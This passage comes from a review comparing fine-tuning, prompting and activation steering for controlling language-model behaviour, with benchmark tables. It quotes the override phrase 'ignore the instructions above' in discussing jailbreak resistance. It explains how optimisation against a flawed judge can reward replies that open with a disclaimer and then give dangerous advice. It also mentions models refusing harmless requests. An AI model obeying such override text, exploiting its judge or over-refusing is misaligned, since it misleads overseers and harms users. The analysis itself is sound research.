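| Confidence threshold | 62.3 | 11.5 | 26.2 | 57.6 | 14.3 | 28.1 |
| GRPO | 80.7 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat the filter here. The filter removed most of Llama's hallucinations, but it more than tripled the wrong refusals. Fine-tuning made the model better at the task, which a filter can't do. Most of the gain in correct answers came from ordinary GRPO, and FaithRL then roughly halved Qwen's hallucinations at the price of more wrong refusals. (The researchers' main score weighs correct and hallucinated answers in the same proportions as their reward, so the separate shares give a fairer comparison.)

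FaithRL training took 13.7% more graphics-processor time than GRPO and adds no checking step when the model is in use. It mainly needs data in which someone has marked the evidence for each answer, which few operators have for their own conversations. Gui and colleagues didn't compare FaithRL with a trained controller for a frozen model, and they tested it on questions rather than dialogue. Choi and colleagues did compare fine-tuning with such a controller, using conversations about Wikipedia passages, and fine-tuning scored higher on groundedness than their tree search.

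### Is a prompt enough?

The best-known comparison with prompting is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well different methods make a model bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it follows an unrelated instruction. It covered 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

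A judge gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a low score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

The table combines results from AxBench with two later methods, as reported by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*.

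| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| HyperSteer (later) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR (later) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that prompting beat all existing methods, followed by fine-tuning. However, they counted LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it learns to change the model's activations, not its weights. LoReFT is a controller by the definition used for the other methods, and it came second, ahead of LoRA, which does change the weights. The simple steering vector did very badly, so the amount of training seems to matter more than whether a method changes weights or activations.

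Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders, which had also done poorly, come close to LoRA when labelled examples guide the choice of features. They therefore compare better with other controllers, but LoRA itself scored well below the prompt.

A-PSR did overtake the prompt, by learning to imitate it. Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. A-PSR instead computes a strength for each token in every layer:

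strength = max(0, a · w + b)

Here a is the token's activation, and w and b are learned. If a · w + b is −0.4, the controller does nothing. If it is 1.5, the controller adds 1.5 times the steering vector, multiplied by an overall setting the operator chooses.

The controller's lead over the prompt shrank from 0.140 on the smaller model to 0.045 on the larger one, because the larger model followed prompts much better. If this trend continues, tests on small models overstate how useful controllers would be on strong ones, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend.

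In a second test, Heyman and Vandeputte checked whether four models obeyed instructions about format, such as how many sections to write. Prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time on average and A-PSR 67.7%. A simpler version that acts on one layer reached 87.9% when combined with the prompt, but average coherence fell from 87.4 to 84.2. A controller may therefore still help an operator who already has a good prompt.

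### Counting the side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, and its results largely supported the original conclusion. The study measured how strongly each method expressed the concept and how much the method harmed fluency, knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and other qualities. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also doing more overall damage.

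On the 2-billion-parameter model, for example, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered the relevance of replies by 0.48, while the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. The overall comparison gives equal weight to eleven side effects, so an operator who cares mostly about one of them could reach a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues found that some controllers beat the prompt on individual abilities.

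Prompting doesn't always outperform steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) confirms that prompts are best on AxBench but reports that its own steering method beat them on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with three models. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that AxBench's concepts are often very specific and that its test instructions were not designed to suit them. Getting a model to mention a concept, such as a bridge, is also quite different from stopping it from helping with a crime.

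The best argument for controllers over prompts is that they can better resist users who try to get around the rules. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering methods to introduce or suppress concepts in Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Prompting was still better at introducing concepts, though their methods narrowed the gap. For suppression, their steering withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompts. A user can't target a vector inside the model by writing "ignore the instructions above", as they can with a prompt.

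A controller can also be the better choice when a model is already safe but refuses too many harmless requests. In the Sysformer experiment, the two Llama models refused far fewer such requests with the trained module than with an ordinary safety prompt.

### New base models and new users

Prompts and filters work on text, so an operator can use them with another base model without changing them, though they may work less well. A policy adapter works with another model only if that model has the same vocabulary. A steering vector fits the activations of one model, so an operator has to compute a new one for each replacement. Developers also have to repeat fine-tuning for each new model. With FaithRL, they would have to recalculate the reward too, because it depends on the old model's error rates.

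Even if a controller runs with a new model, it may help less than before, as happened with Kim and colleagues' mathematics module and the critic in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. A provider that updates a model can therefore unintentionally make its customers' controllers less effective, so customers need to repeat their safety tests after each update.

Yang and colleagues tested how well the methods work when users change language. They trained the methods in English, then gave the 2-billion-parameter model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They divided each method's average improvement in those languages by its improvement in English. The prompt kept its full benefit, with a ratio of 1.00. The ratio was 0.92 for both LoRA and A-PSR, 0.57 for HyperSteer and 0.46 for the simple steering vector.

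Steering mostly still worked in the other languages. HyperSteer raised the concept score by about 0.80 points both there and in English, but it lowered relevance by 0.72 in the other languages, compared with 0.34 in English. Checking only the controller's intended effect would miss this larger loss of relevance.

Users also differ in what they consider safe. People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among LaMDA's crowdworkers, and Thoppilan and colleagues didn't study how the crowdworkers disagreed. The researchers combined all their rules into one safety score, so an operator can't use it to be stricter about medical advice and more relaxed about rude jokes. Every method that learns from such labels has this problem, but an operator who uses a prompt can write different rules.

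### Exploiting the judge

A method that uses a judge's scores to select replies or train a model will also favour replies that the judge overrates. Tuan and colleagues measured this effect directly, which is rare, by rescoring the same methods with reward models not used in training or selection. The table shows the average correlation between the requested and measured levels, where 1 is perfect control and 0 is none.

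| Method | Safety, original judge | Safety, new judge | Helpfulness, original judge | Helpfulness, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match of three replies | 0.670 | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.106 |
| Fine-tuning, standard | 0.411 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.174 |
| Fine-tuning, ExMATE | 0.428 | 0.231 | 0.284 | 0.215 |

Choosing among three replies seemed to control safety far better than fine-tuning when measured with the original judge, but the methods were nearly equal with the new one. The correlation fell by 61% for the choice among three and by 46% for ExMATE. Tuan and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuning didn't overfit the original reward models, but a drop of almost half makes that uncertain. Some drop would occur without any exploitation, since two judges never agree completely. However, the larger drop for choosing among three, which consults the original judge on every reply, does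 suggest exploitation. The researchers give no results with the new judge for reinforcement learning, which had the highest safety score with the old one.

The danger grows with stronger optimisation. Suppose one reply in 200 opens with a reassuring disclaimer and then gives dangerous advice, and the judge wrongly gives it the highest score. If the program picks the best of 3 replies, such a reply is among them 1.5% of the time, rising to 63% if it picks from 200.

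Training with a KL penalty has the same weakness. If the flawed reply scores 1 and every other reply scores 0.7, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the flawed reply by exp(0.3/β). Its share rises from 0.5% to 9% when β is 0.1, and to 67% when β is 0.05. Better training makes the flawed reply more common because it brings the policy closer to that optimum.

Controllers and fine-tuned models are both vulnerable to mistakes by the judge that scores them during training. These mistakes are harder to notice if the same judge also supplies the final score, as in SafeCtrl-RL. Once the mistakes are noticed, a controller is easier to correct because the operator can remove it and keep the rest of the system. Restoring a fine-tuned model's old weights also discards everything useful that the model learned in the same training run.
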